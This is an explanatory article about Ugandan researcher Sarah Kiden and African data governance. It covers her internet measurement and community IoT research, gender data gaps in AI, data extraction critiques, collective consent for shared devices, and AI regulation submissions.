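# Sarah Kiden on data governance and data protection in Africa

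## Who Sarah Kiden is and where she has written about data

Sarah Kiden is a Ugandan technologist and design researcher at the University of Southampton in England. She has run computer systems at a Ugandan university, studied the performance of African internet connections, represented internet users at an international body and done doctoral research on connected devices for neighbourhood groups. Several parts of her work involve data governance, the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and profit from data, though it is seldom the stated subject.

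African governments and companies now hold a great deal of information about the people they deal with. In *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries*, Nanfuka (2025) pointed to national identity systems, compulsory SIM card registration, online platforms and mobile phones as the large collectors. Writing for CIPESA, a policy organisation in Kampala, she complained that many African countries still lack the structures to govern this data, which feeds worries about data breaches and surveillance.

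### The basic terms

Suppose a woman in Kampala installs a free weather app. She taps "agree" to give it access to her location and contacts, and from then on her phone sends both to a company in another country.

The company is the collector, but it is harder to say whether she consented. Consent is a person's informed and freely given agreement to a stated use of their data. A forecast requires her location but not her address book. If the notice was twenty pages long, or the app would not open until she accepted, her tap is weak evidence that she agreed to anything in particular. The people in her address book did not agree to anything, though their numbers have also left the country.

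She gets a forecast, and the company gets a record of where she goes, which it can sell to advertisers or use to build other products. Critics call this data extraction when outsiders collect data across a whole population and keep most of the control and benefit. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reported such a criticism from one of its fellows, the open-data advocate Kwamboka, who had seen western startups use weak government oversight in Africa to gather large amounts of personal information. The observation is Kwamboka's, not Kiden's. Calling this extraction also implies that the exchange is unfair, which a company could reasonably dispute if its users understood and liked its terms.

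Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people and gives those people rights over it. Uganda's law has been in force since May 2019. According to *Data Protection in Uganda*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, it covers anyone who handles personal data inside Uganda and anyone abroad who handles the data of Ugandan citizens. On paper, then, the weather company has to obey it, perhaps alongside the law of its own country. A Kenyan student in Kampala with the same app would have to argue that the company collected her data in Uganda, because the rule about companies abroad mentions only citizens.

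In a second example, a farmers' cooperative puts a small weather station on its roof, the station sends readings over the internet, and the members vote on who may see them. This is data stewardship, which means managing data on behalf of the people it concerns, whether through a cooperative, a trust or some other body. A member who loses the vote may still have her data shared against her wishes. The station is part of the Internet of Things (IoT), which Mozilla defines as everyday objects with an internet connection that lets them send and receive data. If the farmers helped decide what the station records, the designers were using co-design, a method in which the future users of a technology help decide what it does. Most of Kiden's doctoral work concerns cases like this second example.

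### From university systems to internet policy

Kiden has a first degree in information technology from Uganda Christian University and a master's in information systems from Uganda Martyrs University, according to *Kiden Sarah (Ms), Christian University, Uganda*, a speaker biography from the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations forum on internet policy. She then worked for Uganda Christian University, first as web and e-learning administrator and later as Head of Systems, according to ICANNWiki's *Sarah Kiden*. She also trained engineers in campus network design, network monitoring and system security for the Research and Education Network for Uganda (RENU), which connects the country's universities and research institutions. Northumbria University's *Sarah Kiden* lists her as a member of RENU's core engineering team who coordinated this training.

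These jobs may have led to an interest in the control of data, since whoever runs a university's servers decides, in practice, who can read what is stored on them. This is an inference from the kind of work she did. ICANNWiki lists her interests as open-source software, internet policy and public interest technology.

In parallel, Kiden worked on internet policy. She came to internet governance through DiploFoundation, which teaches the subject, and then moved to ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's domain name system. Within ICANN, the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) represents the interests of ordinary internet users. Kiden's *At-Large Statement of Interest (SOI) Form*, last revised in November 2020, lists her as secretariat of the African regional group from 2016 to 2020 and then as a member of the committee. She stood for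 a second term in *Acceptance of nomination* (Kiden, 2022). She stepped down on 16 May 2023 and told her African colleagues in a message that day (Kiden, 2023).

Kiden drafted two of the formal comments that committee members write on ICANN's plans. One responded, in 2017–2018, to new sections of a draft report on competition and consumer trust. The other was the African group's 2020 statement on ICANN's regional plan for Africa. Both titles concern ICANN's own business, and neither mentions personal data. Kiden spent several years speaking for users at ICANN, where companies and governments also argue their case.

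### The internet measurement project of 2017–2018

In September 2017, Mozilla (2017) named Kiden one of eleven Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows, chosen from more than 300 applicants. The fellowship placed technologists interested in privacy, security and net neutrality in non-governmental organisations for ten months. Kiden's host was Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute in Cape Town.

According to ICANNWiki, her project there looked at broadband performance, internet peering and user behaviour in Africa. Broadband performance is roughly how much data a connection carries each second and how long a message takes to arrive. Peering is the direct exchange of traffic between two networks. If two networks in the same city do not peer, an email between offices a kilometre apart can leave the continent and come back, which slows it down and sends it through equipment that foreign companies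 run.

The agenda of the *AIS’18 Internet Measurements Workshop* (2018), a training day on 6 May 2018 linked to the Africa Internet Summit, lists a talk called "Broadband performance in Uganda" by "Research ICT Africa - Sarah", who is almost certainly Kiden. The agenda contains no results, so it doesn't show where she thought African data went. Two days later, Research ICT Africa presented a broader analysis at the summit, *Internet performance in Africa* (2018), which covered speed, delay and where content is hosted. The institute's listing credits no individual author.

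Other people working on the same problem did publish findings about routes. Some of this discussion was hosted by Measurement Lab (M-Lab), a consortium that maintains the largest open collection of internet performance data. M-Lab's *AFRICOMM 2018 and AFRINIC-29* credited Amreesh Phokeer and Josiah Chavula with work showing that African traffic often takes paths outside the continent, which adds considerable delay. Chavula spoke just before Kiden at the May workshop, on latency and local content. He also wrote *Local content use, hosting and distribution in Africa* with Phokeer and Enrico Calandro, which traced the servers and routes behind about 1,100 local news websites and compared the results with household surveys from seven African countries.

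In *A Call to Arms*, Wurah, Anya and Benson (2025) still described an African internet that sends traffic through Europe and depends on outside firms for critical services, including the look-up system that turns a web address into a server's number.

This is partly a matter of data governance. Routing traffic through Europe gives nobody there a right to use the data, but it means that companies an African regulator does not supervise control cables and often servers. The arrangement for the measurements seems different from the weather app's, because M-Lab's collection is open and a researcher in Kampala can study Ugandan connections without asking a foreign firm for permission. By 2018, that collection was growing by more than two million measurements a day. The title of Kiden's talk concerns speed, so these inferences about control, though reasonable, should not be credited to her.

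### Connected devices and artificial intelligence

Kiden next held a Marie Curie research fellowship, funded by the European Union, on a doctoral programme called Open Design of Trusted Things (OpenDoTT). The programme began at the University of Dundee and moved to Northumbria University, with Mozilla as partner throughout. It aimed to train five researchers to design and campaign for connected products that are more open, secure and trustworthy. In her 2020 candidate statement for the ICANN committee, Kiden described her part as exploring small, local IoT technology and the support that communities and neighbourhoods need to use it well. She studied a community fridge in Dundee, where people share food.

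According to the European Union's project record on CORDIS, her strand argued for enabling communities to make more informed decisions about the implications of IoT design. This is close to consent but differs from it, because a group can decide how a device should work without each member agreeing to a particular use of their data.

During her doctorate she held a second fellowship with Research ICT Africa, on gender and artificial intelligence from an African perspective. CCAIS's *Dr Sarah Kiden* lists her as a postdoctoral researcher in trustworthy AI systems in the University of Southampton's research group on citizen-centred AI. Responsible AI UK's *Dr. Sarah Kiden* describes her research on how people without technical training can understand and trust AI systems, and on ethics, governance and public participation.

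### Her pieces and talks, in order of date

- **6 May 2018.** "Broadband performance in Uganda", a talk at the Africa Internet Summit's measurement workshop. The agenda lists no co-presenter.
- **4 November 2020.** Kiden (2020), in *Gender and artificial intelligence readiness in Africa*, asked whether new technology can address an unequal playing field. Research ICT Africa published this 17-page working paper in Cape Town, and Kiden is its only author.
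- **7 December 2020.** Kiden (2020), in *Co-designing IoT with Communities*, presented her doctoral project in an ICANN At-Large webinar on connected devices and the domain name system. The slides carry her name alone.
- **26 January 2021.** Kiden (2021) deposited the data from the first year of the doctorate with Northumbria University, under the title *Co-designing the Internet of Things with Communities*. She is the sole author.
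- **2021.** At MozFest, Mozilla's festival, Kiden was a "wrangler" of the Sustainability Space. OpenDoTT explains the role as leading and curating sessions on how to make the internet and various data processes greener.
- **31 August 2021.** "Localisation and Internationalisation", an OpenDoTT Studio session on adapting software to different languages and places. Kiden hosted it with Solana Larsen, the editor of Mozilla's *Internet Health Report*.
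- **2 December 2022.** Kiden (2022), in *OpenDoTT Deployment Dataset*, released material from a later stage of the fridge research, which combined a prototype with a five-day field visit. She is again the sole author.

Kiden has also contributed to submissions on AI regulation to the United Nations and the UK Parliament.

Of these works, the 2020 working paper addresses African data most directly, in an argument about missing data and foreign technology. The Ugandan broadband talk also concerns Africa, but it is about how well connections perform, not the personal information that passes over them.

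The rest relates to African data only indirectly. All seven participants in the research behind the 2022 dataset were based in the UK, and their views on a fridge in Dundee are at best a hint of what a group in Kampala would want. The webinar slides list two African organisations, Kijiji Yeetu in Nairobi and the Zuri Foundation in Limpopo, South Africa, among other community initiatives that include groups in London and California. The slides report no fieldwork with either African organisation.

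The same slides include the most direct wording of this topic's central question, "Who controls it?" It is one of five questions that Kiden took from Mozilla's *Internet Health Report*, where it stands for decentralisation and is about the internet everywhere. She also listed considerations of internet health among the next steps for her own project. A later slide is headed "Context (One size does not fit all)", which is a good reason to be careful about applying her Scottish findings to African countries.

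## The 2020 paper on gender and AI: missing data and foreign technology

Kiden wrote the November 2020 working paper *Gender and artificial intelligence readiness in Africa* as a fellow of Research ICT Africa's Regional Academic Network on IT Policy. Chenai Chair had announced a series of AI policy papers under the network, with gender as one of four themes. Kiden wrote that few African governments were promoting AI research and that policymakers needed baseline studies of how common AI was on the continent. She also wanted researchers to find out who took part in designing the technology and how it affected different groups.

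The University of Southampton's catalogue entry for Kiden's paper has no abstract, so it doesn't show which countries she covered, what figures she used or what she recommended. The title doesn't mention a specific country, data protection or foreign companies. It shows only that in 2020 she connected gender with Africa's readiness for AI and asked whether new technology could reduce an inequality. None of the other works listed under her name has a title about data extraction or bias in data on women. Arguments on those subjects have to come from other researchers, some of them at the same institute.

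### What "readiness" measures

In this field, readiness usually means a government's capacity to adopt AI and benefit from it. *Government AI Readiness Index*, a page from Canada's International Development Research Centre, describes a ranking of 194 countries and territories. The ranking covers the availability of open government data, digital skills and education, the capacity of private companies, whether there is a national vision for AI, and data protection and privacy laws. In 2019, high-income countries with strong AI strategies dominated the top ten. Kiden may have used a different measure.

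National scores of this kind can hide gaps between women and men. Two countries where 40 percent of adults have basic digital skills would get the same score for skills, even if the rate is equal for women and men in one but 60 percent for men and 20 percent for women in the other. A public service that runs on AI would shut out more women in the second country. Detecting this difference requires gender-disaggregated data, meaning figures that separate women from men.

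### How missing data lead to faulty systems

Kiden's colleagues at the institute, Sey and Ahmed (2020), wrote about this the same year in *An African perspective on gender and artificial intelligence needs African data*. They explained that algorithms learn from real-world data, and that most traditional datasets have left out women and other marginalised groups. A system trained on these datasets can unintentionally repeat old biases or create new ones. They found that Africa was worse placed than other regions, because it had hardly any separate figures for women and men on who can get online, who has digital skills and who takes part in the digital economy.

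Missing data also make it harder to notice that a system is failing. Suppose a lender tests its loan software on 1,000 past borrowers, 800 men and 200 women. The software predicts repayment correctly for 90 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women. That makes 720 and 120 correct predictions, or 84 percent overall. If the lender never recorded which borrowers were women, it sees only the 84 percent and can't tell that the software is less accurate for women. It could add thousands of women to the software's training data and still not know whether the software treats them fairly. Data2X's *Gender Data and Equitable AI* (2025) makes the general point that gaps in gender data limit the ability to detect and address bias.

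Software from abroad is a further difficulty. Sey and Ahmed advised African policymakers to assess critically whether foreign data and research are relevant locally. A loan model trained on data from Europeans with monthly salaries might treat a market trader's irregular cash income as a sign of risk, even if many of those Europeans were women.

CIPIT (2026), a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, still cited Sey and Ahmed's brief when it wrote about data curation. It defines curation as everything from collecting and selecting data to cleaning, labelling and updating them. Women's records can be lost at any of these steps. If more women than men lack an identity number, a clerk who deletes every form without one will remove more women's forms than men's, even if the original survey was balanced.

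### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures suggest that the shortage persists. Tech Labari's *Women and AI*, an article about Ghana, reports that 17 percent of African countries publish gender-disaggregated data on internet use and 11 percent track mobile phone ownership by gender. Out of 54 or 55 countries, that is about nine and six countries respectively. The percentages are secondhand, so they are better as a guide to the size of the gap than as an exact count.

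Internet access has improved. In 2019, 20 percent of African women and 37 percent of men were online, according to the book chapter *Gendered digital inequalities*. By 2024 the shares were 31 and 43 percent, according to Dibbassey's *Why gender-inclusive AI matters for Africa*. If the two sets of figures are comparable, women went from being just over half as likely as men to use the internet to almost three-quarters as likely. They may not be comparable, because if only about nine countries report internet use by gender, a percentage for the whole continent must be partly estimated.

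Counts of phones and connections also don't measure much of what keeps women offline. Research ICT Africa's long-running After Access surveys ask people how they use technology. The institute's *Phones aren’t enough* (2025), based on remarks by its director, Pria Chetty, contrasts the survey results with the usual explanation that women only lack devices and coverage. The institute has since added interviews and other qualitative research in four countries. ITU's *Beyond the Access Gap* (2026), the programme entry for a July 2026 session on this research, lists some of the barriers. Women ration mobile data because of its cost, and some husbands control when their wives may use a phone.

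This also affects the quality of commercial data. If a couple shares a phone registered in the husband's name, the phone company's records may show the wife's activity as his. A model trained on those records would misrepresent both of them.

Data on harm were even scarcer, at least for the 2010s. The EQUALS Research Coalition's *Sex-disaggregated ICT data in Africa* covers eleven indicators of access, skills and leadership in international databases from 2010 to 2019. The coalition had no data to analyse on what it called the "Dark Side of ICT", so it reviewed existing research instead.

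### Data extraction in the Pollicy report

A government may have no figures on women's internet use while a social network holds daily records of what the same women do online. Iyer, Achieng and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams*, complained that companies conceal the data they collect from Africans, so that governments cannot use it for the public good. Neema Iyer, who founded the civic technology organisation Pollicy in Uganda, and her co-authors reviewed the literature and interviewed experts. Their report describes practices but does not measure how common each one is.

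They call the wider problem digital extractivism, a form of exploitation in which digital goods and services sold across borders continue the colonial practice of grabbing value and accumulating wealth. The resource can be minerals, labour, culture or data. They list nine methods, including tax avoidance, high-interest loan apps and data extraction. In their account, technology companies take advantage of weak data protection law and weak local competition to collect information about users' identities, behaviour and beliefs, then profit mainly by selling insights to advertisers or political players.

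Their example is Free Basics, a Facebook app that lets people use selected online services, including news, job listings and health information, without paying for mobile data. Facebook launched it in 2013, and by July 2019 it was live in 28 African countries. The data go to Facebook's proxy servers, computers that stand between the user and the website. A woman who uses the app to look up a clinic can therefore leave a record with Facebook, although the clinic has nothing to do with the company. Without the app, she might not have been online at all. Iyer and colleagues object that Facebook decides which sites people can reach and keeps what it learns from them.

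Iyer and colleagues are less convincing on the sums involved. They value the data extraction market at $2.14 billion and expect it to reach $4.9 billion by 2027. But they have just used "data extraction" in its technical sense of retrieving data from various sources and cleaning it, which any shop might do with its own sales records. The figure looks like an estimate of the market for data extraction tools, and it doesn't measure how much value anyone took out of Africa.

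They also argue that African companies copy these practices, through lack of awareness or to stay competitive. SafeBoda, a motorcycle-taxi app in Uganda, shared user data with CleverTap, an analytics company in the United States. In February 2021 Uganda's information technology authority accused SafeBoda of doing so without users' consent. The authority later cleared the company, which rewrote its privacy policy. Iyer and colleagues still present the case as an example of data leaving Africa for the global North. The data did go there, but the clearance makes the case weak evidence that SafeBoda broke the law.

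Kiden's paper came out seven months before the Pollicy report by Iyer and colleagues. Kiden asks in her title whether technology can help, while Iyer and colleagues state a conclusion in theirs. Her question doesn't address who collects the data or who profits, so it is compatible with both their view and the opposite one. Claiming a closer match between the paper and the report would be guesswork.

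### Whether "extraction" is the right word

Iyer has compared the rise of data to the South African diamond trade of the 1860s. A strong objection is that a diamond is gone once a mining company ships it abroad, but a user whose browsing record Facebook copies still has her phone and contacts, and has had free use of some websites. Her record is also worth very little until a company combines it with millions of others, so the company could say that it made most of the value.

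The best reply is that copying data helps people only if they can access the copy. Companies can treat data about their customers' preferences as a trade secret, as Iyer and colleagues point out, and intellectual property rules can keep African users from accessing detailed satellite images of African villages. Tech Policy Press' *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya’s Silicon Savannah* describes a similar problem in farming. Hundreds of thousands of Kenyan smallholders supply data to platforms such as DigiFarm. They keep their own knowledge, but they have to pay if they want the analysis that depended on it.

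This reply works when the collector keeps exclusive control of the data, but it is much weaker for an open collection such as Measurement Lab's internet data. It also weakens the emphasis on foreignness. Lenders, researchers and government bodies can all use the Kenyan farmers' data, and a farmer who has to buy back the analysis is no better off buying it from a seller in Nairobi than from one abroad.

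Iyer offered another test in Stanford HAI's interview *Neema Iyer* (2022). She objected that non-African corporations enrich themselves with African data without ensuring "the return of equivalent profits". Free Basics might pass this test if its users valued the service highly enough. But there is no agreed way to price one person's data, so the company and its critics could reach opposite answers.

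Scholars also disagree about the comparison with colonialism. Some treat "data colonialism" as a metaphor and think that capitalism explains the practice well enough. The media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2022) reply that the colonial element is real. They argue that a neo-colonial legacy still shapes how capitalism develops, citing Free Basics, and that taking value through data is a new appropriation of resources on a par with the historical seizure of land. The first claim is easier to defend, because colonial land seizures deprived people of their livelihoods and copying a browsing record seldom does.

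### Being counted and being exposed

Planners need information from women to include them in statistics, but that information can also be used to harm them. *Women experience privacy differently* (2026) counts privacy violations among the harms of AI that disproportionately affect women. For example, Iyer and colleagues describe loan app lenders that copy a borrower's contacts and messages to judge whether she will repay, then contact people close to her to shame her if she does not. A woman whose husband controls her phone has a further reason to fear such a call.

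Iyer and colleagues also report that the United Nations refugee agency denied aid to refugees who refused to register on its biometric systems, which identify people by physical traits. In Ethiopia, some refugees thought the iris scans were checks for disease. Some feared their data would reach the governments of the countries they had left. Registration made refugees visible to the agency that fed them, but their consent was hardly free or informed.

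The title of Kiden's paper does not resolve this tension. Part of the answer is that planners and companies need different information. A ministry deciding where to open training centres needs to know roughly how many women in each district use the internet, but it doesn't need their names or messages. A sample survey like After Access can provide that number without tracking anyone's phone. Small groups still need care, because a table of salaries for a district's only three women engineers would come close to identifying them.

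Data protection law could also address women's exposure separately. The chapter *Gendered digital inequalities* draws on interviews with activists, legal experts and others about privacy and AI, and considers what a gender-responsive data protection law would contain. Other proposals would give people control of the records about them through collective stewardship.

The lender with the 84 percent success rate has a harder problem than the ministry because it cannot compare its results for women and men without knowing each borrower's gender. It could ask borrowers for permission to use their gender for testing, store it apart from the loan files and delete it afterwards. It would not need their contacts for the test.

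## Community-run devices: consent and collective control of data

Kiden's doctoral research was about connected devices for shared places, and she did most of it at a public fridge in Scotland. Asking each person for permission is harder in such places than it is for a lender, which knows who its borrowers are. A sensor in a shared kitchen, for example, collects data about whoever turns up, and often nobody has a list of their names.

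### The Dundee West End Community Fridge

The fridge is on Perth Road in Dundee. Residents and businesses donate surplus food, and anyone can take some. The Courier's *Gate Church launches community fridge offering free food in Dundee* compared it to a food bank that doesn't require a referral and can offer more than tins and packets. In *Reducing food waste in Dundee* (2022), an organiser posting as "lynsey" wrote that it had been running since July 2019 as a project of Transition Dundee, a community-led social enterprise. It has outlasted Kiden's research, and Dundee Community Food Network (2025) still listed it in December 2025, open from 11am to 2pm.

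Kiden wanted to explore how the IoT could help communities create and maintain their own technology and other publicly shared objects. In *OpenDoTT Current IoT Practices Dataset*, Kiden (2021) called the fridge a "suitable case study" but did not list her selection criteria. It fits her aim well because it is a household appliance that no single household controls. It also fits her research focus, which Creative Dundee's *PKN26 Sarah Kiden* (2020) described as grassroots communities and neighbourhoods. She kept the same fridge in the second year for continuity.

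In the first year she volunteered at the fridge, observed how it worked and shadowed its staff and volunteers. She also recruited 26 people through a sign-up form, recommendations and social media, and interviewed them in person, by phone and over Zoom. She had prepared probes, small tasks or kits that participants use on their own to record parts of their daily lives, but pandemic restrictions prevented her from using them. The dataset contains interview transcripts and notes, photographs, and sample forms and announcements.

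In the second year Kiden built a prototype and used storyboards and an online whiteboard to discuss it. Seven people took part in interviews and workshops, some in person and some online. Online recruitment had brought in few participants, so she organised a five-day field visit. In her description of the dataset, she doesn't say what the prototype measured or whether it collected data about anyone. Seven people can reveal a lot about a design's flaws, but they are too few to show what the fridge's visitors in general would accept, and people who agree to attend a workshop may be unusually interested in the project.

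Neither year's case study was in Africa. All seven participants in the second year were in the UK, as were 18 of the 26 interviewees in the first. Kiden doesn't give the countries of the other eight, but she mentions interviews with a London community fridge and four other organisations, which matches the five names on her ICANN slides. Those five include the groups in Nairobi and Limpopo but none from Uganda, so a few of the eight were probably in Kenya or South Africa.

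Kiden, Strohmayer and Yee (2023), in *Before the Tech Bit*, drew two lessons from the fridge. Digital projects should take a community's priorities seriously, and any technology they introduce should be locally relevant and serve the real priorities of grassroots organisations. These design lessons also matter for data, because leaving out a sensor that the volunteers have no use for avoids the question of who controls its readings.

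### Kiden's ICANN talk and the localisation session

Kiden had already presented the project on 7 December 2020, in a webinar for ICANN's At-Large community. The abstract published by ICANN (2020) includes the question of what opportunities there were for the IoT "in the spaces we share with other people". The French transcript, ICANN's *At-Large Capacity Building Webinar* (2020), records an interpreter's words, so it is a better guide to her meaning than to her wording. She explained co-design as developing something with a group instead of for it. She reported that her participants welcomed technical advances but told her they sometimes had other problems to deal with first.

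Kiden's example of good design was the Prayer Companion, a device that researchers at the University of London made for a convent. It displays world news for the nuns to pray about. The nuns spent little time with technology, but they could manage this device without changing much about how they lived.

Kiden presented Mozilla's five questions about internet health and urged her listeners to consider them early in a project. One of them was "Who controls it?", to which she added the question of who has the power. She did not answer either question for the fridge. Privacy and security came last of the nine themes on her slide of early findings, after themes such as belonging, social exclusion, health and funding. The order may mean little, but it fits what her participants told her about their priorities.

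She was firmer about security. Her slide noted that newcomers to the IoT are not security experts and added, "we should not require them to be!" In the talk she said that people like herself, who develop the technology, are responsible for making it secure. This seems right for encryption and software updates, which few visitors to a fridge could assess. But visitors can judge whether they want a camera there without understanding encryption, and a designer who decided that for them on safety grounds would be taking away their say.

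Kiden closed with the computer scientist Mark Weiser's remark that the most profound technologies "are those that disappear" into everyday life. That ideal suits the Prayer Companion, but it is hard to reconcile with consent, because people can't agree or object to a sensor they haven't noticed. The fridge would need at least a sign telling people about its sensor.

The language of the sign matters too. Kiden told the webinar that one solution would not suit everyone, mentioning bus drivers, farm workers, people in cities and rural areas, and speakers of English and local languages. On 31 August 2021 she co-hosted the session on localisation, with Peiying Mo and Zibi Braniecki as panellists. OpenDoTT's report of the session, which attributes none of its points to her, describes localisation as changing part of a product for a particular group of users. Internationalisation is the preparation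 that makes this possible. The Firefox browser has more than 10,000 pieces of interface text.

Translation would not be enough where many visitors can't read, and somebody would have to explain the sensor aloud. Olivier Kouami, who joined the 2020 webinar from Senegal, wrote in the chat published by ICANN that the challenge was basic literacy, not only web literacy.

### What a sensor on the fridge would record

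Suppose the volunteers in Dundee decide to add a sensor. This is an illustration, and none of it comes from Kiden's findings.

A thermometer that sends a reading every ten minutes would warn the volunteers when food might spoil, and would record almost nothing about people. A switch on the door would record the time of each opening. The log would contain no names, but a volunteer who saw a neighbour arrive at five past eleven could find her visit in it. If she always came at that time, the volunteer could also work out how often she needed free food.

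A scale under the shelves would record how much food each visitor took. Fridge organisers may want this record because totals help persuade funders. In the 2022 proposal to Dundee's climate fund, lynsey wrote that the fridge had saved more than 220 tonnes of food. *Community Fridge*, a guide for people who run these projects, suggests a poster asking visitors to weigh their food. A camera could also estimate amounts, but it would record visitors' faces.

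The Scottish Community Alliance (2022) pointed out that community fridges can reduce the stigma of asking for food, partly because people don't have to register with a council or charity. A camera would bring back a kind of register, and a door log combined with a scale would come uncomfortably close to one.

Who can see the readings depends on where the sensor sends them. Many cheap devices send data to the manufacturer's servers, where the manufacturer and anyone with the volunteers' password may be able to read it. In the webinar chat, Seun Ojedeji mentioned Sonoff devices, which rely on a Chinese cloud service but can run Tasmota, alternative software that keeps the data local. Using Tasmota would keep the data away from a foreign firm, but it wouldn't stop a volunteer from snooping.

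It is harder to say who could consent to the sensor. Transition Dundee could buy and install one. The Courier reported that a community fridge must register as a food business with the local authority, so someone is already responsible for food safety, but that doesn't give them authority to consent for visitors. Asking each visitor doesn't work well either. If 55 of 60 regular visitors accept a camera and five refuse, the camera can't easily leave out the five. Either those five can veto the camera or they have to stay away, and someone who relies on the food is hardly free to refuse.

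A volunteer could switch the sensor off by taking out the battery, the account holder could do it by closing the account, and the manufacturer could do it by shutting down the service without asking anyone in Dundee. Andrei Kolesnikov, who spoke after Kiden at the webinar, warned about devices that send data and carry out commands through an unknown cloud service. Switching off a sensor doesn't delete its old readings, so the group would also have to decide who can delete them.

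Another attendee, Sivasubramanian Muthusamy, asked in the chat who owns connected devices and who is accountable for their security. He gave a household refrigerator as an example of a device with a clear owner. For a shared device, the volunteers would have to write down who owns it and who is accountable for its security.

### From individual consent to group decisions

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in smart homes and public spaces, where it is impractical to notify everyone affected and ask for their consent. Data about one person can also reveal something about others, and one person's refusal does little to change how a company operates.

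With individual consent, each person accepts or rejects terms that the collector has usually written, and a refusal covers only that person's data. Under collective stewardship, a group or its representative sets terms for everyone. The fridge's visitors might allow a door log but no camera, require deletion after a week and let funders see only monthly totals. They could change these terms later. As with the farmers' weather station, the decision would also bind anyone who was outvoted.

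Pollicy, Iyer's organisation in Uganda, has published a proposal for collective control on a much larger scale. In *Collective Data Protection*, Arias González, Rodríguez and Mishra (2025) of the Global Solutions Initiative, a separate body, argue that people often can't identify who processes data about them and lack the market power to insist on better terms. They cite unauthorised Nigerian websites that sell people's sensitive personal and financial data for as little as 100 naira, about six US cents.

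They recommend that African states recognise organisations that can represent people with similar interests in negotiations with online services. Their model is the trade union, and they suggest adapting South Africa's Labour Relations Act, which supports collective bargaining. Governments could begin with executive directives or by extending their data protection laws. The African Union and smaller regional blocs would help countries recognise each other's representation rights. Later legislation would settle the legal status, funding and responsibilities of the negotiating organisations.

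The union comparison is useful up to a point. A strike works because the employer still needs its workers. Users who leave an app together deny the company new data, but it keeps the data it already has. If the app is also their only affordable source of credit, leaving may hurt them more than the company. The threat to leave is often weak, so a legal right to negotiate would matter a great deal. Arias González and colleagues do not explain how members would choose their negotiators or what a dissenting member could do.

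Collective control of data has some official support. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union’s Data Policy Framework*, the framework encourages member states to try new approaches in areas including collective privacy rights and data stewardship. Kiden raised the question of power in her talk but did not propose a body to exercise it.

### Who speaks for the group, and who pays

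The volunteers know the fridge best, but they may be less dependent on the food than many visitors and keener to have figures for the next grant application. Rather than have the volunteers decide for everyone, Kyi and colleagues propose a "consent assembly", a randomly chosen panel with a similar demographic make-up to the affected population. The panel would hear from the different sides, then decide whether to consent and on what conditions. Ireland has used panels of this kind to deliberate on abortion and same-sex marriage.

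Random selection normally requires a list of people, and the fridge works partly because nobody keeps a list of its visitors. Volunteers could instead invite every tenth visitor over several weeks. Frequent visitors would be more likely to be invited, which is perhaps fair because the sensor would record them most.

A panel can still miss a small group with a lot to lose. Suppose one visitor in ten has a particular reason to fear a camera, such as a violent former partner. A random panel of 12 has a 28 percent chance of including none of these visitors (0.9¹²). With 30 members, the chance is about 4 percent. Even if a woman in this position is on the panel, she could be outvoted, or might not want to explain herself to her neighbours. Kiden included social exclusion and "the unseen" among her themes, and told the webinar that projects do not always welcome everyone equally.

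The best reply is to limit what a majority can decide. The group could vote on a thermometer, but anything that identified individuals would need the agreement of everyone it recorded. In practice, this would rule out a camera for the fridge.

The Courier reported that the fridge costs about £30,000 a year to run and that its organisers feared for its future after the Scottish Government rejected a funding application. Public donations covered the gap. A project in that position can't spend much on panels and facilitators. Kyi and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants reached agreement in 97.5 percent of the privacy scenarios set for them, in just over three minutes. That is encouraging, but people would probably take longer to settle a disagreement about a real camera. Their own assembly is a speculative design, and they leave trials to later research. The volunteers' cheapest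 option is to collect less data, since a thermometer with a display on the fridge door needs no assembly.

### How far the Scottish findings apply in Africa

*Before the Tech Bit* recommends starting from a community's priorities. A researcher in Uganda could follow this method, but the priorities would have to come from the people there. Kiden also used an African idea in her largely Scottish research, naming its first theme "Ubuntu", a southern African term that she explained as a sense of belonging.

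Jabhera Matogoro wrote in the webinar chat that farmers in rural Tanzania wanted to monitor their crops with the IoT but lived far from even 2G mobile coverage. He feared that the technology would widen the gap between town and country. Kolesnikov answered that a village could run its own small cloud on a few computers, using low-power radio to connect the devices, and mentioned a similar farming project in Haiti. Such a system could keep the data in the village, but whoever looked after the computers would have a great deal of control over that data.

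Earlier in the webinar, just after Kiden's talk, Matogoro had asked her whether the IoT could help extend connectivity in Africa. She replied that Africa lacked the right policies but that this was changing, and gave Uganda as an example. She recalled that in about 2018 there had been a call for regulators to introduce new rules on connectivity and internet providers. A group of Ugandans without a licence expressed interest, and it had since become possible to operate as a community network, which local people run for themselves. This was the closest she came in the talk to discussing control of technology in Uganda. Her example concerns permission to run a network, and a village with that permission would still have to agree on who may read the data passing over the network.

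## Regulation: her submissions and the enforcement of data protection law in Uganda

In *Responsible AI Governance*, a response to the United Nations, Kiden and 24 co-authors called for more thought about transfers of data across borders, especially where a country has no data protection law or an inadequate one (Kiden, Stahl, Townsend and colleagues, 2024). They didn't name any such country. Uganda has a data protection law, but its elections of January 2026 showed how much its effect depends on who applies it and to whom.

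### The response to the United Nations

The UN's advisory body on AI asked for comments on its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, and Responsible AI UK, a British research network, invited its partners to contribute. Thirteen answered a survey and 20 joined an online call on 22 February 2024. Volunteers then drafted the separate sections of the response. Kiden is the first-named author and one of three contacts, but the response doesn't identify which sentences she wrote. The positions are the group's, and its members all worked at British institutions.

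The group wanted countries to regulate AI systems wherever people use them, "whether the companies are registered locally or not". A system can serve people in one country while its data are stored in another. They also wanted legally binding rules alongside voluntary ones, because companies that regulate themselves can choose cheap options with little accountability. Their example was Britain's Post Office scandal, in which courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people because of faulty accounting software. This is a slightly odd example of self-regulation, since the courts were applying binding law, and it better illustrates what can happen when a court trusts an institution's records over the defendant.

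Elsewhere in the response, the group called new legislation "far from desirable" and preferred to adapt existing arrangements with help from civil society. The two positions are consistent only where a country already has binding law and enforces it.

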